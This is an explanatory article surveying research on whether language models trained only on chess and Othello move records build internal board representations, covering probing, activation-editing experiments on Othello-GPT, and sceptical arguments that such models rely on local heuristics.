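# Do language models that play chess and make pictures have internal world models?

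## What is disputed and how a network's internal state is read

A language model is a neural network that learns to continue sequences, usually of text but sometimes of other symbols, such as the recorded moves of a board game. Several research groups have trained such networks only on lists of moves, with no picture of the board and no statement of the rules. The trained networks still produce a legal next move almost every time. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained one on random games of Othello, and the move it ranked highest was illegal in 0.01% of test positions.

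Whether a chess move is legal depends on the position, which the list of moves does not state. Moving a bishop from f1 to c4, for example, is legal only if the bishop is still on f1, the squares in between are empty and the move does not leave the player's own king in check. A network could produce legal moves by using the earlier moves to work out where every piece stands. It could also produce legal moves most of the time by relying on many small regularities, such as that bishops often go to c4 once the king's pawn has moved, without working out the position. Researchers disagree about which of these happens.

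Researchers also disagree about larger systems. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that a network trained to predict the next word "is learning a world model". She contrasts his view with that of researchers who attribute the same success to approximate retrieval from memorised text. In a 2022 survey that she cites, specialists in language processing split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in any non-trivial sense. The argument is hard to settle for chatbots, partly because nobody can write down everything that a paragraph of English implies about the world, whereas it is possible to write down everything that a list of moves in a board game implies about the board.

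### Next-token prediction and the legal-move test

A language model receives its input as tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. A token is a word or part of a word in English text, and can be the name of a square in a chess record. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, the network makes this prediction a very large number of times on real games. Each time, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (its internal settings) so that the token that actually came next gets a somewhat higher probability. The usual measure of error is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the true next token. After the opening move e2e4, a network trained on human games learns to give replies such as e7e5 a high probability because people often play them.

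This training procedure never scores the network on where the pieces are. If the network develops a representation of the board, it does so because that helps it predict moves.

Toshniwal and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, proposed using chess to study this. They wrote each move as its starting square followed by its destination, so e2e4 means the piece on e2 moved to e4. The notation doesn't show the type of piece that moved or mark captures and checks. Each square is one token, so a move takes two tokens, or three when a pawn reaches the last rank, with the third naming the piece that replaces it.

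The notation lets a researcher stop in the middle of a move and see how the network completes it. For example, the record e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 can be followed by f1 alone. The piece on f1 is a bishop, and the pawn that blocked it has left e2, so it has exactly five legal destinations: e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. The answer counts as correct if the network's most probable next token is one of these five. The legal-move test measures the share of positions in which the model's top prediction is a legal move. Li, Hopkins and colleagues report that the chess networks learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy.

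A high score rules out blind guessing but doesn't show how the network arrives at its answers, so researchers also examine its internal state. Much of the score could come from heuristics, local rules that give the right answer in many cases without computing the full position. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, repeat a warning from earlier work that even a badly wrong model can score well on next-token accuracy. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a flawless tic-tac-toe program could be a table of move sequences and resulting boards, and hardly anyone would say that such a program has a model of the game.

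### Why games serve as test cases

The *state* of a game is the set of facts that determine what can happen next: which piece stands on each square, whose turn it is and, in chess, a few facts about the past, such as whether the king has moved. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), a study of networks trained on several variants of Othello, describes a game by its starting board, a validation rule that gives the legal moves on any board, and an update rule that gives the board after any move. Anyone who has these can replay a list of moves and get the exact state after each one.

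Because the moves of a chess game determine the position exactly, researchers can test claims about a network's internal state. If a pattern in the network is said to stand for "black knight on c6", a chess program can check this against thousands of positions. If the network is said to rely on that pattern, researchers can use the rules to work out which moves should become legal or illegal when the pattern is changed. Games are also easy to generate in any quantity, and there are far too many possible games for a network to memorise them all. However, games are small, closed and unambiguous, so applying a result about chess to ordinary language requires further work.

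### Activations, probes and interventions

Nearly all the networks in this debate are transformers, the design behind modern chatbots. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention first adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and then a small network processes the updated vector and adds its output. After the last layer, a final step converts each vector into probabilities for the next token. The chess networks that Balogh and Jelasity trained have 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers.

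A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes at each layer while it processes an input. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the activations differ for every game and every move. If the network represents the board, it does so in the activations. After g1f3, for example, something in the 768 numbers would have to reflect that a knight now stands on f3.

f3 may not correspond to any single number, so researchers train a second, much smaller system, called a *probe*, to find the pattern. A probe is a classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property, such as the content of a square. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the word in this sense in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers because a probe measures the network at some point without changing it.

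To build a probe for the square f3, a researcher runs the trained network over many games, saves the activations after each move, and has a chess program label each position with what stands on f3. The 13 possible labels are the six kinds of piece for each side plus "empty". The probe learns to predict the labels from the activations, and the researcher measures its accuracy on games it wasn't trained on. A linear probe computes each label's score as a weighted sum of the activations *x*, then uses the softmax function to turn the scores into probabilities, written softmax(*Wx* + *b*). A nonlinear probe has an extra layer between the activations and the scores, so it can combine facts. If a network encodes only whether a piece belongs to the player whose turn it is, for example, only a nonlinear probe can recover whether the piece is white or black, because that requires combining the piece's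 owner with whose turn it is.

A probe should measure whether the network has put the board into a convenient form, so a more capable probe is not necessarily a better one. The list of moves already determines the board. Activations that merely preserved the moves would therefore contain all the information needed to reconstruct the board, and a powerful enough probe could do so even if the network had not. Alain and Bengio illustrate the general point by comparing a photograph of a lion with the raw computer code of the same picture. The code holds more information, but a person who needs to run away can use only the photograph.

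*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several ways to guard against a probe that learns the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. One is to scramble the labels and train the probe again. A probe that can learn the scrambled labels is memorising. Selectivity, the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and on the scrambled ones, tends to be high for linear probes and low for nonlinear ones. Another way is to train the same probe on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about the game. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also count a world model as learned only if no equally simple function could read the state directly from the raw input.

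A network's activations can contain information that plays no part in its output, so even a well-controlled probe finds only a correlation. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of probing. To test whether the information affects the output, researchers use an *intervention*, in which they edit the activations during a run and check whether the output changes as predicted.

At the start of a chess game, White's bishop on f1 cannot move because pawns stand on e2 and g2. A researcher could give the network the real list of moves but shift its activations until the probe reads e2 as empty. If the network then gives high probability to bishop moves along the diagonal through e2, it was using the representation that the probe found. If the probe's reading changes but the predicted moves do not, the board that the probe reads may be a by-product. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent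 Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, make such edits by adding a vector to the activations *x*: *x*′ = *x* + α*p*, where *p* is the direction that a linear probe associates with the desired content of the square and α sets the strength of the edit.

A successful intervention is stronger evidence than a failed one. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that probes mainly support the claim that the information is present, while interventions mainly support the claim that behaviour depends on it. But Li, Hopkins and colleagues note that editing one layer alone is unlikely to work, because later layers also draw on information that the edit didn't change. A null result may therefore mean that the network ignores its representation of the board, or only that the researcher missed a copy of it.

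### Two meanings of "world model"

Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. In the older and more common usage, a world model is a simulator that takes a situation and an action and predicts what comes next. Ha and Schmidhuber built a well-known example for a car-racing video game in *World Models* (2018). One component compressed each frame into a vector *z* of 32 numbers. Another learned to predict the next vector from the current one, the driver's action *a* and a memory *h* of earlier events, in symbols *P*(*z*ₜ₊₁ | *a*ₜ, *z*ₜ, *h*ₜ). A small controller used both components to drive. For a second game, in which the player dodges fireballs, they trained a controller entirely inside the simulator's predictions and then moved it to the real game. A 2026 survey, also titled *World Models*, still defines the term as a predictive model of how an environment changes and how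 the change depends on an agent's actions.

In work on chess and Othello networks, "world model" usually has a more modest meaning. Researchers ask whether a network built only to predict tokens contains a *state representation*, a pattern in its activations that corresponds to the state. Such a network might represent the current position accurately but be unable to simulate future moves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call the phrase "overloaded" and deliberately leave simulation out of their definition. They also point out that a simulator like Ha and Schmidhuber's need not contain a world model in their sense, since it could predict well without any simple internal image of the state. Chawla and colleagues also use the term to mean a representation. For the dispute about games, the most useful definition is a state representation that follows the rules of the domain and that the network uses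 to produce its output. A board that can be read from the activations but doesn't affect the choice of moves would not qualify.

Mitchell asks for much more. She describes the world models in human minds as "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work", which capture causes and yield predictions. Such a model lets a person answer questions about situations that never happened, such as how a dog on a crossing would have reacted to a driver's horn. Mitchell wrote in 2025 that she knew of little evidence for such detailed models in language models. Someone who shares her standard can accept every probe and intervention result on an Othello board and still disagree with those who say the network has a world model, so it helps to check which sense an author has in mind before counting a result for or against.

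### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The question matters in practice because it bears on how a network handles new situations. An input is *in distribution* if it resembles the network's training data and *out of distribution* if it differs from that data, for example in length or style of play. For a network trained on games between strong players, another such game is in distribution, while a game of random legal moves is out of distribution. The Othello network's 0.01% error rate is an in-distribution figure because the test games came from the same random process as the training games.

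Heuristics can seem to work perfectly on data like the training data and then fail on different data. Mitchell describes two systems with weaknesses that ordinary tests had not revealed. An image classifier for skin cancer learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy, because doctors had more often photographed malignant growths with a ruler beside them. Another system played the video game Breakout very well, but its performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle by a few pixels.

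A chess network that computes the position and applies the rules to it should, in principle, handle strange positions as well as common ones, while one that relies on regularities of normal play should make mistakes where strange positions depart from them. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think the crucial question behind the debate is often whether high performance has any chance of generalizing beyond the tested inputs. Either expectation about strange positions could be wrong, though, because a state representation can itself become inaccurate on unusual inputs, and a rich enough set of heuristics might handle many unfamiliar positions.

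Researchers hold roughly three positions. Some hold that a network trained on moves alone builds an internal board and uses it to choose its moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) support this view in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, where seven different language models all recovered the layout of the Othello board. Sceptics think the networks use many local patterns that together only resemble a board, and they can cite Balogh and Jelasity, who got every chess network they trained to make illegal moves. Others think that having a world model is a matter of degree. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, distinguishes a weak sense, in which the state can be read from the activations, from a strong sense, which also requires coherence, causal use and success in new situations.

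## The case that models build an internal board: the Othello experiments

The best-studied internal board belongs to a network that predicts moves in Othello. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on a 64-square board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must go on an empty square and trap a straight, unbroken line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour. Every trapped disc then flips to that colour. A player with no legal move passes, and when neither player can move, the one with more discs wins.

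Mitchell works through an opening in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. Letters name the columns and numbers name the rows. At the start, D4 and E5 hold black discs, and D5 and E4 hold white ones. Black, who always goes first, plays E3. This traps the white disc on E4 between black discs on E3 and E5, so it turns black. White now has three legal moves, D3, F3 and F5, and plays D3. This traps the black disc on D4 between white discs on D3 and D5, so it turns white.

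The written record of this opening is just "E3, D3". It shows which squares hold discs, because discs never leave the board, but it doesn't show their colours. To work out that E4 is now black, a reader has to know that E5 was black when Black played E3. A disc can also change colour many times in one game. A network that represents the board therefore has to do more than remember which moves occurred.

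### A network trained on moves alone

Li and colleagues trained a transformer on such records and named it Othello-GPT. It has 8 layers, and the vector for each move contains 512 numbers. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) gives its size as 25.3 million parameters, or weights. The vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, since the four central squares are full from the start. The weights began at random values, and nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to C5 or that there was a board.

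They trained one copy on championship games between people, from a collection of about 140,000, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The random games contain no strategy, so a network can learn only which moves are legal from them. Before training, the network's top prediction was illegal in 93.29% of positions. Training reduced this to 5.17% for the championship copy and 0.01% for the random-game copy. Nearly all later experiments use the random-game copy.

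Memorisation can't explain the low error rate. Black can open with C5, D6, E3 or F4. Li and colleagues removed every game that began with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and trained a new network on 20 million of the rest. Its top prediction was still illegal in only 0.02% of test positions, although none of the test games were in its training data.

They looked for a board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations after each layer. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong. Nonlinear probes got only 1.7% wrong after the seventh layer, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. For the championship copy, the lowest error with nonlinear probes was 9.4%.

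### Flipping one disc in the activations

The next step was to test whether the network uses what the probe reads. For example, in the opening above, White's legal moves after Black plays E3 are D3, F3 and F5. A researcher who wanted the network to predict moves as if the disc on E4 were still white would make the following edit.

1. The researcher runs the network on the record "E3" and pauses after the fourth layer. The probe takes the activations *x* and classifies E4 as black.
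2. The researcher writes down a target board *B*′, which is identical except that E4 is white, and computes the probe's error *L* against that target. When a probe is trained, an algorithm changes the probe to reduce the error. Here the probe stays fixed and the algorithm changes the activations: *x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*, where α sets the size of each step. It repeats this until the probe classifies E4 as white.
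3. The fifth layer processes the edited activations. In a longer game it would also draw on the activations for earlier moves, which the edit left alone, so part of the old board would return. The researcher therefore makes the edit again after the fifth layer, and after each layer up to the last.
4. The final step turns the activations into probabilities for the next move, and the researcher compares them with the legal moves on the target board.

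On that board White's legal moves are C4, D3, E2, E6 and F5. D3 and F5 were already legal before the edit. C4, E2 and E6 have become legal because each traps a black disc against the white disc on E4. F3 is no longer legal because the disc it would have trapped on E4 is now White's own. If the network uses the edited board, the five legal moves should be its five most probable. If the edit has no effect, F3 will stay in the top five in place of at least one of the new moves.

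Li and colleagues scored 2,000 such edits. For each, they took the network's *N* most probable moves, where *N* was the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves missing. In 1,000 positions that legal play can reach, the predictions after the edit averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions scored against the edited board. In another 1,000 positions that legal play can never reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

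The unreachable positions are the harder test. The edited board in the example is one of them, because Black cannot play E3 without flipping E4. Since edits work on these boards too, the network probably has a separate, adjustable representation of each square and works out legal moves from whatever those representations contain. If the activations held only a record of past moves, an edit might work by changing that record to one of a slightly different game, but no game leads to an unreachable board.

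Edits worked best when they began after the fourth layer. The earliest layers do not yet represent the board reliably, and an edit that begins near the end leaves too few layers to compute the new legal moves.

The same technique can show which squares a prediction depends on. Li and colleagues edited each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the network's top move fell. For the copy trained on random games, almost all the large drops came from editing the squares that made the move legal, which were those holding the trapped discs and the disc at the far end of the line.

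### Why the labels "mine" and "yours" matter

Li and colleagues concluded that the network stores the board in an essentially nonlinear form, because linear probes had failed. Nanda and colleagues found that the probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and for either player a move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs, whatever their colour. Nanda and colleagues therefore labelled a disc "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and "yours" if it belongs to the opponent.

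The first two moves of the opening show how the two sets of labels differ.

| Square | After Black plays E3, White to move | After White plays D3, Black to move |
|---|---|---|
| E4 | black, "yours" | black, "mine" |
| E5 | black, "yours" | black, "mine" |
| D4 | black, "yours" | white, "yours" |
| D5 | white, "mine" | white, "yours" |

When White plays D3, the disc on E4 stays black, but its label changes from "yours" to "mine" because it is now Black's turn. The disc on D4 keeps the label "yours" because it flips from black to white. Suppose the network stores "mine" on a square as one direction in its activations and "yours" as the opposite direction. The black disc on E4 then produces opposite activations before and after White's move, and a linear probe for "black" cannot give both the high score they should get.

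A linear probe cannot work out a disc's color by combining whether the disc is "mine" or "yours" with whose turn it is. Let *m* be +1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let *t* be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when *m* and *t* have the same sign. A linear probe that can read both computes a score *am* + *bt* + *c*. The two black cases score *a* + *b* + *c* and −*a* − *b* + *c*, and the two white cases score *a* − *b* + *c* and −*a* + *b* + *c*. Each pair adds up to 2*c*, so the black cases cannot both score higher than the white ones, whatever values of *a*, *b* and *c* the probe learns. A nonlinear probe can combine the two facts to get the color, which would explain why nonlinear probes succeeded with the original labels.

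Nanda and colleagues' linear probes got at most 75.0% of squares right when the labels were black, white and empty. When the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", they got 90.9% right after the first layer and 99.6% after the seventh. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own 8-layer network and found similar results, 75.8% with the first set of labels and 99.5% with the second. Attention heads are the units within a layer that collect information from earlier moves. Both groups found heads that attend only to every other move, some to the current player's moves and others to the opponent's. Nearly all the heads in the third and fourth layers of Hazineh and colleagues' network worked this way.

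The new labels also made editing simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at every layer, with no step-by-step search. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73. A search that adjusts hundreds of numbers until a probe gives the desired answer might succeed for reasons unrelated to how the network normally works. That is much less likely with a fixed direction, so these edits are better evidence that the network uses the board.

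Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for flips. A linear probe identified the discs that the latest move had flipped, with an F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) of up to 97%. When they subtracted this direction for one flipped disc, the network's predictions moved most of the way towards those for a board on which the disc had not flipped, with 0.49 errors on average, against 1.69 without the edit. The activations therefore contain information about how the board has just changed as well as its current contents.

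Nanda and colleagues warn, based on the earlier failure, that a probe built on labels that seem obvious to a person, such as black and white, can miss a representation that is simple in other terms. They compare this to finding a neuron that encodes the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron would look like a nonlinear representation of distance, but the squared distance is exactly the quantity used in Newton's law of gravity.

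### Other networks and a more structured probe

Othello-GPT is one small network, so several groups have asked whether the result holds for other models. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on Othello games: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. With the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. With only 2 million games, the error rate was roughly 8% to 17%. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, it was between 2.8% and 6.2% even when they were trained on the full set.

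Their evidence that the models share an internal board is less direct than Li and colleagues' probes. They took two models' activations on the same games, learned a linear mapping from one set to the other, and measured how closely the mapped activations matched. The similarities ranged from 69% to 97%. But this compares the models only with each other, not with the actual board, so two models could score highly because they had picked up the same regularities in the order of moves. These models had also trained on only 20,000 games. With that many random games, their top predictions were illegal 24% to 38% of the time. They had not learned the rules well, so their similarity is weak evidence that they share an accurate board.

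In a more direct replication, Chawla and colleagues trained networks of the same size as Othello-GPT on several variants of the game, and linear probes with "mine" and "yours" labels recovered the board in all of them. In one experiment, a single network learned two versions of ordinary Othello that used the same tokens for different squares. The probe directions for the two versions at first looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). After the researchers rotated one set as a whole, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions rotated the same way.

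They then gave the network a game in one version and applied a single learned rotation to its activations at one layer. At any layer except the last, this produced nearly perfect predictions for the same game in the other version. The network apparently represents the board the same way in both versions, regardless of which token names which square.

A linear probe for the whole board amounts to a list of 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three possible contents. Nothing in the list connects "mine on C4" with "mine on C5" or with "yours on C4". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, designed a probe that builds in these connections. It learns one vector *r* for each square, one vector *f* for each of the three contents, and a linear map that turns the network's activations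 into a matrix *B*. The score for content *c* on square *s* is

*r*ₛᵀ *B* *f*𝒸

The probe thus uses one vector for "mine" on all 64 squares, and one vector for C4 whichever of the three contents that square has. A tensor product is the table made by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of another. The probe is named after tensor products because it treats a board as a sum of them, one per square.

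With 52 numbers for each square and 2 for each content, the probe classified 99% of squares correctly while using 57.5% as many parameters as the linear probe. When Lee and colleagues compressed the linear probe to the same size with a standard method, its accuracy fell to 85%, so the 192 directions share the structure that the new probe assumes. Edits based on the new probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once.

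The vectors for the squares also reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of the vectors nearest to each square's vector belonged to squares that touch it on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares accounted for 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were.

Some of this structure could come from the probe or from the positions that arise in Othello, so Lee and colleagues ran two controls. When they replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same game positions, the figure fell to 24%. When they trained the probe on boards with randomly assigned colours, the figure fell to 3%. Both control probes still classified 99% of squares correctly on their own data. The statistics of Othello positions therefore explain part of the structure, but the network's activations add a good deal more. Lee and colleagues show that the network's board can be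 broken down into squares and contents, but they do not claim that the network itself keeps these as separate components.

### Whether the probe computes the board

The oldest objection to these results is that the probe, rather than the network, may compute the board. Li and colleagues' probes were nonlinear, and *Agentic Large Language Models* still raised this possibility in October 2026. In Othello, the activations would then hold only a list of who had played where and when, and the probe would work out which discs had flipped.

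Li and colleagues' comparison with an untrained network is a partial answer. Probes on the untrained network did better than chance because random weights scramble the record of moves but don't destroy it. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong on about 53% of squares, while the nonlinear probe was wrong on 26.2% for the untrained network and 1.7% for the trained one. The two networks had the same design and the probes were of the same kind, so the drop must come from training.

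Nanda and colleagues report a much lower baseline, in which linear probes on an untrained network got 34% to 37% of squares right. Always answering "empty" would do better, so this baseline probably understates what random activations contain, and Li and colleagues' figure is the safer comparison.

A probe could beat even a sound baseline without the network tracking the board, because training might only have taught the network to store the list of moves in a form the probe can use more easily. Control tasks with scrambled labels don't rule this out, because disc flips follow a simple rule, and a probe that fails to memorise arbitrary answers might still learn part of that rule.

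Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, addresses the gap by measuring how much of the board is predictable without computing any flips. Garg trained classifiers on simple summaries of the moves, with no access to the network, and called their best accuracy the floor. The ceiling is the accuracy possible with the full list of moves. In Othello it is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. A probe's accuracy *A* can then be expressed as the share of the gap between floor *F* and ceiling that it covers:

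*U* = (*A* − *F*) / (1 − *F*)

A value of 1 means the probe recovers everything the summaries miss, and a value of 0 or less means the summaries alone do at least as well.

Garg used three summaries, each adding to the one before. The simplest gives only the position of the square and the move number. The next adds whether either player used the square in the last four moves and how far it is from the latest move. The richest adds whether the square has ever been played on, by which player and how long ago. This amounts to the board as it would look if discs never flipped. Garg then trained new probes on the original Othello-GPT and compared them with the floor set by each summary.

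| What the summary contains | Floor | Share covered by linear probe, black/white | Share covered by nonlinear probe, black/white | Share covered by linear probe, mine/yours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square and move number | 62% | 33% | 72% | 96% |
| Also recent moves | 66% | 24% | 68% | 96% |
| Also who placed each disc, and when | 80–81% | −30% | 45% | 92% |

The method ignores the central rule of the game, and much of its 80% floor comes from empty squares, which made up about 46% of the test cases and which anyone can identify from the list of moves. On occupied squares, the richest summary gave the right colour only 64% of the time. A probe could therefore get 75% of all squares right without having learned anything about flips. Garg found such a case in the linear probe with black and white labels, whose accuracy of 74% was below the floor.

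The nonlinear probe with the same labels got 89% right, which covers 45% of the gap. This figure is probably too low, because Garg trained each probe on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original work. Garg describes the results as lower bounds. Putting Li and colleagues' accuracy of about 98% into the same formula would give roughly 90% of the gap. The comparison is rough because the floor classifier might also improve with more training data.

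The result for "mine" and "yours" is much clearer. A linear probe on the network's activations got 99% of squares right, while a linear classifier given Garg's richest summary of the placements got only 80%. Since weighted sums of the activations are enough to recover the flips and weighted sums of the placement record aren't, the network must have done most of the work of computing the flips before the probe was applied. Garg concludes that the claim of an internal board is strongest for this encoding.

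The floor depends on which summaries count as simple. Garg notes that a summary that used rough rules to estimate flips would raise the floor and lower every share in the table. A network that estimated flips this way might also be mistaken for one that computes them, though its rules would have to be very good to get 99% of squares correct. Garg's method also doesn't test whether the network uses the board, so it complements the editing experiments but cannot replace them.

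### Where the internal board falls short

The evidence shows that the Othello-GPT trained on random games has a world model, in the sense of a state representation that follows the rules and that the network uses. A linear probe can read nearly every square, the readings include the effects of flips, and changing one square in the representation changes the predicted moves to match. So training a network to predict moves can be enough to produce such a representation, but these results don't show that every network that predicts legal moves has one, or that Othello-GPT relies on it in every position.

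Hazineh and colleagues found a network whose board was readable but apparently unused. They trained networks with one to eight layers and edited their activations by a different method. At a point in a game, they picked two possible next moves, ran the network on the game with one of them, and changed the activations at a single layer to match the board the other move would have produced. If the network uses the board, its predictions should then resemble those for the other move.

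This worked in the middle layers of the larger networks, and a network with four layers and one attention head per layer was large enough. It failed in a network with a single layer, although a linear probe could read the board from that network about as accurately as from the output of the first layer in the larger ones. The smallest network, with one layer and one attention head, still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time.

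In a one-layer network, only the final conversion into probabilities comes after the edit, so no layer is left to apply the rules to the changed board. This may also explain why edits to the last two layers of the eight-layer network had no effect, even though probes are most accurate there. High probe accuracy at a layer does not guarantee that the network uses the board at that layer.

The network's predictions also get worse as a game goes on. The legal-move test covers only the top prediction, whereas Cao and colleagues added up all the probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves. Averaged over 1,000 games, the total stayed low but rose with the number of moves, reaching 7.1% at move 58. The network also makes more errors after a pass. The record doesn't mark passes, so the network has to infer that the same player moves again. Garg found that its top prediction was legal in 99.94%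 of positions overall but in 98.67% of positions after a pass.

Nanda and colleagues found that the internal board also explains less towards the end of a game. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. If so, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this by applying their probes and the network's own final step to the activations after every layer.

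In the first half of the game, the network usually computed the board before the correct moves. From about move 30, the correct moves sometimes appeared before the board was complete, and this happened more often as the game went on. The pattern persisted when the researchers looked only at the squares that made each move legal. Edits to the board still worked in this part of the game, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit, so the network was still using the board.

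Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one way of finding legal moves. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so it might be enough to check that a square is empty and something simple about its surroundings, such as whether the player's own discs enclose it. The probes are also less accurate in these positions. The researchers could not tell whether the network computes the board less carefully because simpler rules are enough, or uses simpler rules because it has trouble computing the board.

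## The case that models rely on many local patterns

Late in a game, Othello-GPT may find some legal moves by rules simpler than checking the whole board. Sceptics expect language models in general to rely mostly on such rules, a view they held before the Othello experiments. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" it has seen, "without any reference to meaning". They called such a system a stochastic parrot, where "stochastic" means governed by chance.

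Sceptics make a philosophical claim about what text can teach, an empirical claim about what networks have learned, and an engineering claim about how to build reliable systems. Evidence against one claim may not weaken the others.

### What sceptics claim

Bender and colleagues make the philosophical argument that a model trained only on text has no access to meaning. They say that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and that training text contains only the forms. They say the model's output seems to make sense because readers automatically build a partial picture of a writer's beliefs and intentions, even when there is no writer. They also say that generated text can't be grounded in any model of the world, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

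Othello-GPT is a counterexample to that last step, because it trained on form alone and still developed a representation of the board that it uses. The rest of the argument holds. The position strictly determines which moves are legal, so the rules can be worked out from enough games, whereas English text is much more loosely tied to the world. Bender and colleagues also connect meaning to what a speaker intends to communicate, and nobody intends to communicate anything with a list of random moves.

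Proponents of this view claim that language models pass tests of understanding by exploiting accidental cues, and that performance drops when researchers remove the cues. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell gives a 2019 example of a neural language model that did very well on a standard dataset for judging whether one sentence implies another. The model relied on superficial properties such as how many words the sentences shared. That cue fails for a pair like "the judge saw the lawyer" and "the lawyer saw the judge", which share every word although neither implies the other. The model's performance fell dramatically on sentences where the cue didn't help.

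This is shortcut learning, like the skin-cancer classifier's reliance on rulers. Mitchell takes seriously the possibility that newer models have learned far more shortcuts, in finer detail, and are still brittle, though she doesn't assume that they work this way. The first Othello paper did not impress her, because its nonlinear probes could have computed the board themselves. The linear probes did impress her, and she reports in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that she and some collaborators tried to disprove that result and failed.

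In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the stronger empirical claim that language models have nothing like a world model and that "everything that they do is through mimicry". He defines a world model as a lasting and stable internal picture of the things in some part of the world, which the system can update as they change. By this standard an ant has one, since it keeps track of its location as it wanders and can head straight home.

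Marcus's main example is chess. A system can reproduce a standard opening from statistics alone, because its training data contains those moves many times. There are only 20 possible positions after White's first move but billions by the middle of the game, so a system without an internal model of the board should start to make mistakes there. Marcus reports that chatbots do, and that they make illegal moves. ChatGPT correctly explained to him that a queen can't jump over a knight, but in a reader's game it tried to make that move. *LLMs aren't world models* (2025) uses similar reasoning and describes deliberately playing weak moves against a chatbot because the chatbot would not have seen them before.

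These examples come from systems of 2025 and earlier, such as o3 and Grok 3, and are weak evidence about later ones. A system might also make an illegal move either because it has no internal model of the board or because its model has one piece on the wrong square. Marcus himself considers Othello the only solid case he knows of in which a generative system reliably maintains and uses a full model of even modest complexity.

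Alan Turing's 1949 chess program kept an explicit record of the board and updated it after every move, and ordinary software still stores its facts where a programmer can inspect them. Marcus objects that nobody can point to where a language model keeps everything it knows about a particular person, or to the procedure that updates that information. He blames this lack for models' invented facts and failures to follow safety instructions, and concludes that such systems "should never be fully trusted".

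Othello-GPT represents the state of the board without an explicit data structure, so a model that lacks such a structure may still have an internal picture of its subject. But engineers still have reason not to rely on that picture. Researchers needed thousands of labelled positions to find Othello-GPT's board, and they can't guarantee that it will be right in the next game. A programmer who needs a reliable record of the position would do better to store it in a table with 64 entries.

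### Local rules inside Othello-GPT

In 2024 a group of student researchers in a training programme created by Nanda studied how Othello-GPT computes the state of the board and uses it to predict legal moves. They concluded that it probably uses a "bag of heuristics". Mitchell quotes their description: "many independent decision rules that are localized to small parts of the board".

They looked at individual neurons. In each layer of a transformer, the small network that follows attention contains many neurons, and each one responds to some pattern in the activations *x* and adds a fixed vector in response:

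*x*′ = *x* + Σₙ *a*ₙ*v*ₙ, where *a*ₙ = *f*(*k*ₙ · *x*)

Here *k*ₙ is the pattern that neuron *n* responds to, *f* turns the strength of the match into an activation *a*ₙ, and *v*ₙ is the vector the neuron adds. If *v*ₙ points in the probe's "yours" direction for a square, the neuron shifts the probe's reading of that square towards "yours" when it is active. Many neurons affect the same square at once, so the reading depends on their combined effect.

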